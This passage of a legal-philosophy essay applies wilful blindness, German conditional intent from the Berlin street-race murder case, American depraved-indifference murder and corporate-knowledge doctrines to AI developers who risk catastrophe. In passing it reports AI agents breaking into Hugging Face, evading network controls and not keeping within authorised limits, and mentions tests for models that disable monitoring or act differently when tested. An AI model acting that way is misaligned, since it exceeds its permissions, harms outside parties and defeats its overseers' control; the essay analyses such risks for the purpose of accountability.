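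Another way to justify the doctrine is to ask what the person would have done if he had known. Simons mentions this approach, and Greenberg similarly suggests that ignorance excuses only when it explains what someone did. A shopkeeper who buys suspiciously cheap trainers without asking questions does it to make a quick profit, not because he is unaware that they are stolen. Many developers would not be excused either, because they would have released the model however it had tested. But suppose a developer avoids testing the model because he knows that a bad result would make him stop. His ignorance does explain why he went ahead, so this approach excuses him, whereas Sarch's account rightly does not.

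Sarch argues that ignorance, however culpable, can never by itself substitute for purpose. A risk-taker who refuses to find out whether a system will harm people can count at most as knowing that it will, not as intending the harm, because refusing to find out is not a way of trying to cause it.

### What a laboratory can avoid finding out

The clearest case of wilful blindness is a developer that suspects its model has a dangerous ability, has a workable test for it, and chooses not to run the test. Companies have mostly tested for the obvious dangerous abilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. It had not confirmed this ability, but it applied the stricter safeguards it had planned for a model that had it, which is close to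 the opposite of wilful blindness. In 2026 Anthropic also announced that a new model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, so it could hardly plead ignorance of that ability. Ramakrishnan cites this claim in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* as evidence of how fast such abilities are growing.

Narrowing a test is harder to judge. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework for checking models for severe risks and dropped persuasion from the abilities it tracks there. It said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules and by investigating misuse. OpenAI made the change openly, and a company may reasonably decide that some abilities matter less than others. The change would look much worse if staff had privately reported alarming results on persuasion just before it, but nothing public suggests they had. The Financial Times reported in the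 same month that OpenAI had cut its testers' time with new models from months to days. OpenAI answered that it had made testing more efficient. Whether a short test amounts to willful blindness depends on whether the managers who set the deadline thought a longer one would probably find something.

A developer could also narrow an inquiry the way Pentalpha did with its lawyer. He might hire outside evaluators, give them a version of the system without its most powerful tools, and not tell them what his own engineers had seen it do. The evaluators' report would be honest, but his reliance on it would be honest only in the sense that Sham's reliance on the patent letter was. A developer who told the evaluators what he suspected would be in a far better position, even if he could give them only a week.

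An employee who keeps a concern out of writing usually still knows about it. He removes evidence of what he knows, which is a reason to suspect that he knew. His silence can keep his superiors ignorant, however, and if they asked for it, they resemble Sarch's car executive. In September 2025, current and former Meta employees told Congress that the company's lawyers had screened and sometimes blocked research on the harm its virtual-reality products did to children. Meta denied suppressing research and said the employees had built a false story from a few examples. The allegations don't concern advanced AI models, but they describe how a large technology company might manage what it learns.

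Not hiring anyone who would look for the danger is the hardest of these cases to fit to the doctrine. A founder may have no safety team because he has never taken the danger seriously, and he cannot be wilfully blind to a danger he does not suspect. If he suspects it but keeps putting off hiring a team, a court might find him only reckless, because he has not avoided learning any particular fact. In *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, however, Sarch argues that courts that treat wilful blindness as knowledge because the two are equally culpable should also accept some egregious reckless ignorance as a substitute for knowledge.

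Some ignorance is nobody's fault. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had scored so well on most of the company's automated tests of research ability that they could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's next danger level. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of sixteen employees, none of whom thought the model could soon replace a junior researcher. This is weak evidence from people with a stake in the answer. But Anthropic disclosed the weakness, and it had not refused to run a better test.

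Husak and Callender excuse anyone who lacks "reliable, quick, and ordinary" means of finding out. That limit is sensible for a courier with a locked suitcase, but it is too generous to a company that can spend billions of dollars on a training run, because hardly any test for a new danger will be quick or ordinary. Sarch requires reasonably available steps to find out, and higher stakes can make more steps reasonable. If three months of testing could reveal a danger to everyone alive, that is not an extraordinary demand. But the test has to be able to reveal something, and a company is not to blame for failing to run an experiment that nobody knows how to design.

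### A disaster that has not happened yet

Both American rules concern whether a fact exists. Jewell could have opened the compartment and seen the marijuana, but a developer who wonders whether AI will replace humanity in ten years has no existing fact to check. Simons notes that courts have not applied wilful blindness to results such as a death. American law handles those cases through "extreme indifference", a form of murder. He gives the example of an arsonist who switches off a video feed from the house she is about to burn because she does not want to know that someone inside will probably die.

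A developer can still find out a lot today. He can learn whether his model gives working instructions for a weapon, whether it behaves differently when it detects a test, whether it tries to disable its monitoring, and whether outsiders could steal it. He can ask his engineers what worries them. He can be wilfully blind to these present facts even if he could never be certain what they will lead to.

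How much he would learn depends on the quality of the test. Suppose he puts the chance of his system causing a catastrophe at 10%, within the range some developers have given for AI in general. Suppose also that the test would raise an alarm for 90% of systems that would cause a catastrophe and 20% of those that would not. The chance of an alarm is then 9% from dangerous systems plus 18% from safe ones, or 27%. After an alarm, the chance of catastrophe would be 9 in 27, or one in three. After a clean result, it would be about 1.4%.

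If the developer runs the test and stops whenever it raises an alarm, he causes a catastrophe only when the system is dangerous and the test misses it, which has a probability of 1%. If he refuses the test and goes ahead, the probability is 10%, so refusing makes a catastrophe ten times as likely.

The developer thinks an alarm only 27% likely, so he does not believe in a high probability of the fact he is avoiding, and *Global-Tech* does not cover him. Sarch's definition might, since the suspicion it requires can be weaker. Even then, a court could at most treat him as knowing that the test would have raised an alarm. He would then have knowingly taken a one in three risk, which is higher than one in ten but far below the virtual certainty that *Woollin* requires.

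Wilful blindness therefore cannot establish that the risk-taker knew humanity would be replaced, but it can stop him from choosing a low estimate of the danger by avoiding whatever would raise it. If a developer dismisses the danger as nonsense but has told his staff not to bring him evidence against that opinion, a jury might doubt that he holds it as firmly as he claims.

### Laws that require developers to look

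Sarch's account depends on a duty to inform oneself, and three recent laws impose one on the largest AI developers.

| Law | What large developers must do | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable general-purpose models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce "systemic risks" | The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had power to enforce them since August 2026 |
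| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a plan for assessing catastrophic risk, and summarise the assessments when releasing a new model | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a similar safety plan, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, and takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The European code of practice that accompanies the AI Act requires companies that sign it to assess risks including loss of control. SB 53 covers the risk that a model evades its developer's control and contributes to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. It also applies to models that a company uses only internally, and the company must summarise its assessments of those models for the state's emergency office.

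These duties make it harder for a developer to plead ignorance. One who skipped an assessment can no longer say that he wasn't ordinarily expected to check, and regulators can penalise the omission without proving what he suspected. SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. An executive who avoided the evidence and then announced that he knew of no serious danger would have trouble showing that his statement was reasonable. Employees who report a serious danger to the authorities have legal protection, which makes it harder for a company to hide a concern by not writing it down.

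The three laws have gaps. Under SB 53, a company writes its own plan, so it can lawfully choose a narrow set of tests if it describes them honestly. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than the cost of training a leading model. None of the laws can require a test that doesn't yet exist.

Ramakrishnan argues that the fear of lawsuits discourages AI developers from investigating new risks, because a company that discovers a danger creates evidence against itself. Yet society depends heavily on those same companies to discover the dangers. He therefore wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate properly before anything goes wrong. An examiner who chose the tests would have no launch date to protect, and once he had reported an alarming result, the developer would have to defend the risk and could no longer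 say that it had not known about it.

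## The Berlin street race: indifference to whether people die

A developer who has seen an alarming test result can no longer say he didn't know of the risk, but he can still say he trusted that nothing would go wrong. German judges had to decide whether to believe a similar claim from two men who raced their cars through the centre of Berlin.

Shortly after midnight on 1 February 2016, Hamdi H. and Marvin N. stopped next to each other at a red light on the Kurfürstendamm, a busy shopping street. They raced to each of the next two red lights, and N., who had the more powerful car, won both times. H. would not accept defeat and drove on through the red light, and N. chased him. They came out of a long bend with N. in front and saw another red light about 250 metres ahead. Buildings hid the traffic in the side street. H. could still have stopped, but he pressed the accelerator to the floor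 and entered the crossing at 160 to 170 kilometres an hour, more than three times the limit. He hit a car that had a green light and killed its driver, a 69-year-old retired doctor.

A Berlin court found these facts at the men's second trial, and they appear in BGH (2020), a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, or BGH). DW's *Murder verdict partially upheld in Berlin car race death* (2020) adds that the victim was a widower with two children.

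Until then, German courts had treated deaths in illegal races as negligent killings and imposed short prison terms, some suspended, according to Davaanyam, Wolff and Khalaf (2021) in *Developments in German Criminal Law*. In February 2017 the Berlin regional court instead convicted both men of murder and sentenced them to life imprisonment.

### Accepting a death or trusting it will not happen

German law has no category of recklessness between intention and negligence. A court that found only negligence could have sentenced the racers to at most five years in prison, while murder requires an intentional killing and carries a mandatory life sentence.

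But intention is a broad category in German law. It covers aiming at a death, knowing that a death is practically certain, and a third attitude, *dolus eventualis*, in which the person neither wants the death nor is sure of it. BGH (2018), the Federal Court's first judgment on the race, gives the definition that German judges use. The person must recognise death as a possible and not entirely remote result of what he does, and must approve of it or, for the sake of his goal, at least resign himself to it, even if he would rather it did not happen. Lawyers often translate the German term as "conditional intent", but it does not refer to conditional plans, such as a carjacker's plan to shoot only drivers who resist.

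Someone who sees the same danger is guilty only of conscious negligence if he does not accept the death and seriously, not just vaguely, trusts that it will not happen. Suppose two drivers overtake on a blind bend. One has driven the road every night for twenty years, has never met another car there, and is confident that he won't tonight. The other thinks that if somebody is coming, that is their bad luck. Under German law, only the second driver intends to kill. As Davaanyam and colleagues explain, both would be reckless under the *Model Penal Code*, where recklessness does not depend on whether the person accepted the harm.

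Judges have to infer this attitude from the circumstances. The danger of the act is strong evidence, but they must also consider the person's character, motives and state of mind at the time. Several German scholars want a category similar to recklessness, because it is hard to prove what someone had accepted.

The BGH quashed both murder convictions in March 2018, partly because the trial court had found that the men accepted a death when they entered the crossing, and by then they could no longer avoid a crash. An attitude that someone adopts after his last chance to act cannot make the killing intentional. Similarly, a developer who resigns himself to catastrophe only once he can no longer stop his system has not accepted it in the legal sense. A court would have to consider what he thought while he could still stop it.

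At the retrial, N. said through his lawyer that he had "presumed no one would get hurt", according to DW's *Berlin boy racer convicted of murder breaks silence* (2019). The new judges convicted both men again, this time finding that they had accepted a possible death at a point when they could still brake. DW's *Berlin drag racers sentenced to life in prison* (2019) quotes the presiding judge as saying that the case "had nothing to do with negligence".

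In June 2020 the BGH upheld H.'s conviction and quashed N.'s for a second time. N.'s car had not hit the victim, so he could be guilty of this murder only if the two men had decided together to kill, and agreeing to race was not enough. A third Berlin court convicted him of attempted murder in 2021. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up H.'s complaint that the line between accepting a death and trusting that it won't happen was too unclear to support a murder conviction (BVerfG 2022).

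Two AI companies racing each other have not agreed to cause a catastrophe either. Each may still have accepted one, and under German law that does not require a high probability. If a car crossed H.'s path every thirty seconds and blocked it for about a second, his chance of hitting one was roughly one in thirty. Several developers have put the chance of an AI catastrophe higher than that.

### Risking one's own life

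The racers' best argument was that they had put themselves in danger too. If they had accepted that a crash might kill someone, they must have accepted that it might kill them. Davaanyam and colleagues set out the arguments of the first verdict's critics, who thought this would imply a conditional intent to commit suicide, and that it was easier to believe the two men, both in their twenties, expected to survive.

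The first trial court had answered that drivers of such cars feel safe, "like in a tank or in a castle", and ignore any danger to themselves. The BGH rejected this in 2018, because a general claim about fast drivers could not show what these two had felt. It also said it was not obvious that anyone would feel safe at the prospect of hitting a bus at 140 kilometres an hour. The trial court had also contradicted itself by finding that the men accepted serious injury to N.'s passenger, who was sitting beside him in the same car. The BGH said that when a driver has not set out to hurt anyone, a danger to himself that he recognises may be a sign that he trusted things to go well. It did not say that someone who endangers himself can never intend to kill.

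The danger a driver puts himself in can suggest that he trusted nobody would die, and the suggestion is stronger when the danger is greater. A car driver risks little if he hits a pedestrian but a great deal if he hits a lorry, and a motorcyclist is in much more danger in any crash. Safferling (2018), in *Der Motorrad Raser*, describes a motorcyclist who rode at up to 150 kilometres an hour where the limit was 50 and killed a pedestrian who was crossing against a red light. BGH's *Fahrlässige Tötung im Straßenverkehr* (2018) records that the Federal Court rejected the prosecutors' appeal and left his conviction for negligent killing in place on the same day that it quashed the Berlin convictions.

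At the retrial the Berlin judges looked more closely at the crash that H. had foreseen. He thought the front of his car might hit the side of another car, where the occupants had little protection, and he expected his airbag to keep his own injuries slight. He wasn't wearing a seat belt, but he never wore one. In 2020 the BGH agreed with this reasoning. A driver can accept one kind of crash and trust that a worse kind won't happen, so only the crash he foresaw and caused is relevant to whether he accepted it.

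H. also argued that a crash would have lost him the race, so he could not have accepted one in order to win. The BGH answered that he could win only by increasing the risk to the maximum, and that he wanted to win so badly that the other possible results no longer mattered to him. This plausibly describes a gambler, who accepts that he may lose his stake even though losing defeats his purpose. It is less certain that H. thought about airbags and the sides of cars in the few seconds before the crash. Davaanyam and colleagues report that he kept asking afterward how it could have happened, which some lawyers took as a sign that he had never expected it.

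A developer who risks human extinction is in as much danger as everyone else, with nothing like an airbag to protect him. If his system kills everyone, it kills him and his children. By the Federal Court's reasoning, this is better evidence that he trusted no one would die than anything H. could offer, and it counts strongly in the developer's favour.

A developer's own exposure to the danger counts for less in three situations. First, if people survive but lose control of their future, he may expect his money and connections to protect him from the worst of it, as H. relied on his car. Second, even if everyone would die, he may stand to gain more than others if all goes well, such as fame, a fortune or a place in history, so he may favor the gamble for reasons that most of the people he puts at risk do not have. Third, some people care little about their own lives, or would gladly die for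 a cause. An aimer who expects to die along with everyone else, and thinks that worthwhile, does not trust that all will be well, so she gets no credit for such trust.

People also do not gain the right to risk other people's lives by risking their own. A bus driver who races a train to a level crossing is in as much danger as his passengers, but the passengers did not agree to the race.

### Indifference as murder in America

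American law reaches some of the same cases through indifference. In *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946), a seventeen-year-old in Pennsylvania suggested a game of "Russian poker" to a thirteen-year-old friend. He put a five-chamber revolver with one cartridge in it against the boy's side and pulled the trigger three times. The third pull killed him. Malone said that he had not expected the gun to go off and had no wish to hurt his friend, and nobody showed that he was lying. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld his conviction for murder because he had acted in wanton disregard of a result that it considered at least 60% certain.

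The *Model Penal Code* calls a reckless killing murder if the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life". Its drafters thought that some reckless killings are so bad that no fair system could grade them below intentional ones. They set no percentage for the risk and left juries to decide which killings qualify. With odds like Malone's, that decision is easy. A jury applying the same test to AI developers would have to consider the size of the risk, the number of people exposed and how good the reason was for taking it.

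New York has a similar crime, "depraved indifference" murder. In 1983 the state's highest court held that this indifference depended on how dangerous the circumstances were, not on what the killer felt or thought. It abandoned that view in *People v. Feingold* (2006). Feingold had tried to kill himself by sealing his apartment and turning on the gas. Hours later a spark caused an explosion that wrecked neighbouring apartments, though nobody was badly hurt. The trial judge found that he had known of the danger to his neighbours and ignored it, but did not think him depraved. The highest court held, by a narrow majority, that depraved indifference is a state of mind that prosecutors must prove, and reduced his conviction for endangering others to a lesser offence.

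Circumstances can still prove indifference. In 2013 the same court upheld the murder conviction of a drunk driver who killed two people in a limousine after driving the wrong way down a Long Island parkway for more than two miles, past cars that swerved to avoid him. Feingold turned on the gas once and fell asleep, but the driver had many chances to stop, as a developer does over several years.

### An attitude shown in conduct

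Malone liked the boy he killed, so a jury could not have called him indifferent if the word meant a lack of feeling. In 1990 the legal philosopher Antony Duff offered a better account, arguing that a person can show practical indifference to someone by what he does, whatever he feels. Someone who is practically indifferent to other people's lives does not treat those lives as a reason to act otherwise. If H. had felt sick with worry as he approached the crossing and had still accelerated, his worry would have made no difference to anyone he might hit.

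Indifference need not be conscious. In Duff's example, a bridegroom misses his wedding because he forgets about it at the pub. He may have tender feelings when he remembers, but his bride can fairly conclude that the wedding did not matter much to him, since people seldom forget what they care about.

On Duff's account, we can learn little about a developer's attitude to the people he endangers from his public expressions of fear. A developer who signs a statement about extinction and loses sleep over it, but spends and builds exactly as he would have without the fear, is practically indifferent to the danger. A cheerful colleague who thinks the fear exaggerated is not indifferent in this sense if he delays his launch for two months just in case.

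Most people fall between these two, because they give others' lives some weight but not enough. H. told a traffic psychologist that he avoided running the red light at that crossing by day, but took the risk at night. The judges treated this as proof that he understood the danger. It also suggests that the danger affected his choices, at least when it was high enough, although he may have been thinking only of himself. Whether such a person is indifferent depends on how little weight is too little, and that depends on what he took the risk for. H. risked a stranger's life for the pleasure of winning. A developer who takes the same risk to create new medicines has a better reason, and his action may show no indifference if the risk is worth taking.

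### Would he have gone on if he had been certain?

Around 1890 the German jurist Reinhard Frank proposed testing whether someone had accepted a harm by asking whether they would still have gone ahead if they had been certain it would happen. If so, the harm did not matter to them, and their uncertainty was only luck.

Almost every AI developer who fears extinction would stop if he were certain of it, so the test seems to clear him. But it would also clear Malone, who would hardly have pulled the trigger if he had been sure that the gun would fire, and H., who would have lost the race if he had crashed.

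An old German classroom example shows the fault in this test. A young man at a fair bets that he can shoot a glass ball out of a girl's hand. If he were certain to hit her, he would not fire, because he would lose his bet. The test therefore cannot show whether he cares about the girl or only about the bet. Similarly, a developer who cared only about himself would have to stop if his system were certain to kill him, because he would gain nothing from it.

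The test can also lead us to condemn the innocent. The tactical bomber is certain that the children near the munitions plant will die, and he bombs it anyway. If he has a grave enough reason and does all he can to spare them, he cares a great deal about their lives, though not enough to call off the raid.

One could repair the test by removing the person's own stake. Would the developer go on if he were certain that the system would kill everybody else, but leave him and his family alive with everything he had hoped to gain? A person who answered yes would be monstrous, and probably few developers would say yes. But nobody can check the answer, and it seems unfair to convict or acquit a person for what he would have done in a situation he was never in. It is more useful to look at how his conduct changes when the danger does. A person who cares whether people die should slow down when the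 evidence points to greater danger, even if he loses something by it.

### What developers have done

By that measure the record of the leading AI companies is mixed. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped this promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under such rules a company would stop because of the danger only if it would lose little ground in the race. This is some evidence of indifference, though not conclusive, because a company may sincerely believe that stopping alone would only leave the danger in worse hands.

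Other evidence points the opposite way. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused more of its training after another agent evaded its network controls. It also gave up a release planned for October because tests had found that the model did not reliably keep within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Giving up a launch is a real loss for a company in a race.

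A pause can also be weaker evidence of concern than it seems. About 90 metres before the crossing, N. took his foot off the accelerator because he saw that he might hit someone, then pressed it down again. The judges at his second trial took this as evidence that he had understood the danger and chosen to go on. A developer's pause resembles N.'s if he resumes on a fixed date or because a rival has caught up, since it then mainly shows that he knew of the danger. If he uses the time to fix the fault and resumes only when he has good reason to think it is fixed, he has let the danger affect his decision. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training only once it was confident of having additional safeguards, and how it keeps that promise will be better evidence of its concern than the pause itself.

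Calls to slow down are harder to weigh. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed resident outside evaluators, coordination among companies and cooperation among governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators and OpenAI promised to match it, but neither committed to slowing down alone. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released a new model. The companies were a little like racers who shout that they should both brake, but keep accelerating until the other one does. If neither racer can safely brake alone, the shouting is some evidence that they care about the danger, since someone who did not care would hardly ask for a rule that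 bound him too. It would be stronger evidence from a racer who had already slowed down.

All of this applies to companies. If an engineer argued for a longer pause and lost, his employer's decision to go ahead doesn't make him indifferent, though he may have to explain why he stayed.

### Whether not caring can be as bad as aiming

German law holds that H. and a hired killer both intend to kill, and both may receive a life sentence. The *Model Penal Code* also treats extreme indifference as murder. The argument for treating the two alike is that neither gives the victim's life any weight. Someone who aims to kill sees people's survival as an obstacle, and an indifferent risk-taker doesn't care about it, but neither lets it stand in the way of what they want.

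Someone who aims to replace humanity may not care less about people than someone who knowingly risks it. Suppose the first regrets every death her plan involves, spends years looking for a gentler way, and goes on only because she wrongly thinks the new minds matter more. A developer who dismisses a 10% risk to everyone's lives to launch before a competitor gives those lives less weight than she does. If blame depends on how much other people matter to someone, the developer may deserve more of it.

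H.'s motive also mattered to the judges. Under German law, an intentional killing is murder only if it has some further aggravating feature, such as a base motive. The judges found one here in the gross disproportion between a stranger's death and the wish to feel superior by winning an illegal race. It would be hard to call the motive base if someone took the same risk to get a dying passenger to hospital. AI developers also race for different reasons, and one who mainly wants to be first is much closer to H. than one who believes he is preventing something worse.

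Treating acceptance as intention faces a strong objection. If H. intended to kill, so did every racer who crossed the same junction at the same speed with the same attitude and hit nobody, and each would be guilty of attempted murder. Critics of the first Berlin verdict thought this absurd, though the court that eventually convicted N. of attempted murder accepted at least part of this implication. The result would be stranger for AI, since a developer who accepted a catastrophe would be guilty of attempting it each time he released a model that turned out to be harmless. Germany's parliament found a simpler remedy in 2017 by making illegal racing a crime in itself, with up to ten years in prison if the driver endangers others and someone dies. Prosecutors can use that offence without proving that the driver accepted a death.

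An indifferent person is also easier to stop than someone who aims at the harm. H. would have been happy to find the crossing empty, and if someone had closed the side street, he would have raced through the crossing and killed nobody. An indifferent developer would accept a shutdown control that took no extra time or money, even though a developer who aims at human replacement would have a reason to get around it. But indifference becomes as dangerous as that aim when safety takes a lot of time or money, as it usually does in a race.

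## Bank of New England: what a company knows and intends

In the Berlin case, the judges had to work out what one driver was thinking. But companies build the most powerful AI systems, and their staff don't all believe or want the same things. One engineer may know that a safeguard is weak, and another that the next model will strain it. A few employees may hope that machines will replace people, while the managers dread it. Whether such a company resembles the aimer or the risk-taker depends on whether a company can know or intend anything. Courts have had to decide this about banks, supermarkets and ferry operators.

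### Thirty-one withdrawals

American law required banks to tell the government about any cash transaction above $10,000. On thirty-one occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough, a regular customer at a Boston branch of the Bank of New England, handed a teller between two and four cheques at once. Each cheque was for less than $10,000, but he always left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

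Since the offence required the bank to have broken the rule "willfully", the jury had to decide what the bank knew. The trial judge told the jurors that the bank knew whatever any employee had learned in the course of his job. She added that its knowledge was also "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". So if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule, even if no single employee did.

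The jury convicted the bank but acquitted McDonough and two head tellers. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the convictions in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). It reasoned that large companies divide their work into small parts, and that a company should not escape liability just because no single employee held all the information.

The bank had objected that this amounted to convicting it of poor internal communication. The objection is serious, because failing to pass on a message is usually careless at worst. But the prosecution also had to prove willfulness. If no employee had willfully failed to file a report, the jurors could find willfulness only if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference". They were to judge this by how the bank had taught its staff the law, checked that they followed it and responded to warnings.

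The evidence on that point was strong. Branch managers had received an internal memo requiring them to report multiple transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day, and an auditor had discussed the duty with both head tellers. Staff speculated that McDonough was a bookmaker. One teller testified that a head teller had once chosen not to report him because he was "a good customer". Given this evidence, the jury may not have needed to combine what different employees knew.

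### Whether knowledge adds up

Several later American courts refused to combine employees' knowledge. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the government accused a contractor of claiming payment while hiding conflicts of interest from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The trial judge had let the jury combine what different employees knew. The federal appeals court in Washington threw out the verdict because combining innocent pieces of knowledge could make a company liable for a claim that nobody in it knew was false. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire* (2004), a securities fraud case, another appeals court considered whether the particular officers who made or approved the misleading statements had a guilty mind.

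A federal judge in Pennsylvania took a middle position in *United States v. LBS Bank* (1990), accepting that a jury could add up different employees' knowledge but not their specific intent. This seems right. If one person knows that a train leaves at noon and another knows that it is five to twelve, together they have the information they need to catch it. But two people who want different things do not together want a third thing that neither has thought of. For example, an engineer who wants a faster model and a manager who wants a smaller safety budget do not together intend to end human control.

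Adding up what employees know is risky because a company with thousands of them holds so many facts that, after a disaster, an investigator can nearly always find a few that together look like a warning. Requiring indifference as well is the best protection against this hindsight, because it brings in the question of whether the company made any serious effort to put the facts together.

### From Tesco to the senior manager

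English judges took a much narrower view. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the cheaper packets and charged a pensioner the full price. The shop's manager had failed to check the shelves. The House of Lords held that Tesco was not guilty, because the manager of one shop among hundreds was not part of the company's "directing mind and will", which included only people such as its directors.

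This rule made large companies hard to convict. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry's operator. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter, but the judge stopped the trial because the evidence could not show that any one person senior enough to count as the company was guilty. He refused to combine the failings of several people to establish the company's guilt.

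Parliament has since made companies easier to convict. Under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June, a company is guilty of any offence that one of its senior managers commits while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A 2023 law had already done this for economic crimes. Chambers' *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that a senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running all or a substantial part of the organisation, whatever their title, and that good compliance procedures are no defence. The head of research at an AI laboratory would probably qualify, though the leader of a small safety team might not. According to O'Melveny's *Section 250 Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the section also covers some foreign companies, which could matter to American laboratories with London offices.

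But section 250 still requires one senior manager to commit the whole offence. If three managers each know a third of the danger, none of them is reckless about all of it, and the company is not guilty under that section.

Australia's federal Criminal Code instead allows a court to find that a company intended, knew of or was reckless about an offence if its "corporate culture" encouraged or tolerated the offence, or if it failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. Culture includes attitudes and practices as well as written rules, so a safety policy that managers routinely ignore does not protect the company. Prosecutors have rarely relied on this part of the Code, perhaps because a company's culture is hard to prove.

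Suppose a security engineer at an AI company knows that a test environment is connected to the internet, and an evaluator knows that the model under test will attack any computer it can reach. They haven't spoken to each other, and nobody else knows either fact. The table shows whether the company knows that it is endangering outsiders.

| Rule | Does the company know? |
|---|---|
| *Bank of New England* | Yes, though a crime of willfulness would also require something like flagrant indifference |
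| *Science Applications* | No, because no individual knows |
| *Tesco v Nattrass* | No, because neither employee is its directing mind |
| Section 250 | No, because no senior manager knows both facts |
| Australia's Criminal Code | Possibly, if its culture encouraged or tolerated breaking the law in this way |

### How a company can intend what nobody intends

The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that companies have intentions of their own. Every company has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of who decides what and rules for recognising when a decision is the company's. French imagined three executives deciding whether an oil company should join a uranium cartel. One might vote for it to please his boss and another to earn a bonus. If they follow the proper procedure and the decision fits the company's policy of seeking profit, the company joins the cartel for profit,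 even if none of the three cares about profit.

Manuel Velasquez, who writes on business ethics, replied that this is only a manner of speaking, because a company acts only through people and only those people can have the intention behind the act. But French's view helps predict what a company will do. All three executives could retire, and the company would still be pursuing profit through the cartel.

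Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a stronger reason to treat companies as agents, because they showed that a company cannot always simply copy its members' views. Suppose an AI company has a rule that it will not launch a system if the system may escape control and its escape would end humanity. The company's three directors vote on whether each condition holds and on whether to launch it.

| Director | May it escape? | Would its escape end humanity? | Proceed? |
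|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | No |
| Boris | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clara | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each director applies the rule correctly to their own beliefs, but the majority votes contradict the rule. The board votes, two to one each time, that the system may escape, that its escape would end humanity, and that the company should launch it. If every director were equally likely to give any of the four possible pairs of answers to the first two questions, this conflict would arise in six of the 64 possible cases, or about 9%.

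If the company proceeds, neither director who voted for the launch is reckless about extinction. Boris doesn't believe an escape would end humanity, and Clara doesn't believe the system can escape. Anna believes both claims, but she voted against the launch. If majority votes determine what the company believes, it is knowingly taking a risk that nobody who supported the launch believed in.

In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure can always give complete and consistent answers to connected questions if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from the members, counts everyone equally, and settles every question in the same way from the members' answers to that question. The board therefore has to give something up. If it votes only on whether to proceed, it has no agreed view of the danger. If it votes on the two reasons and lets the rule decide, it cancels the launch although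 two of its three directors wanted to go ahead.

When a decision depends on three claims, a company can reach a result that every director opposes. Suppose a board has three directors, and the rule forbids a launch only if the system may escape, nobody could recapture it, and it would then end humanity. If each director rejects a different one of these claims and accepts the other two, all three vote to proceed, yet each claim has a two-to-one majority. A board that decides by its votes on the claims must stop the launch.

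By the same arithmetic, a company could aim to replace humanity. Its charter might commit it to handing control to any AI that is conscious, wiser than people and kind to them. Each of its three directors thinks the latest system lacks one of these qualities, and each names a different one, so all three oppose a handover. But for each quality, two of the three accept that the system has it, and the company starts to prepare the handover its charter requires. On List and Pettit's account, the company intends human replacement although no director does.

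The charter would not excuse the directors. They can see where their votes are leading, and they could amend the charter the next morning. If they let the handover go ahead, each of them is also to blame. List and Pettit accept this, since they hold a company responsible in addition to its members. They are more concerned about disasters like the *Herald*, where many people make small mistakes and nobody seems to be to blame for the deaths.

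### When some of the staff want succession

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024) that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, seemed to feel "okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals". AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay warning against utilitarian influence at AI companies, reports other figures from Critch: about 5% of AI professionals accept human extinction because they think AI will be fitter to survive, and about 10% because they think it will be morally superior.

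These numbers are very weak evidence. Critch based the first range on conversations with hundreds of colleagues. They were not a random sample, and people who enjoy discussing extinction may have been more likely to talk to him about it. The higher figures are second-hand. If the two groups don't overlap, those figures add up to 15%, above the top of his earlier range. Critch also counts as successionists people who merely put their own goals or their group's ahead of humanity's survival, and he compares them to tobacco companies. Many of them are closer to an indifferent risk-taker than to someone who intends human replacement. His estimate suggests such people exist in the industry, but it cannot show how common they are.

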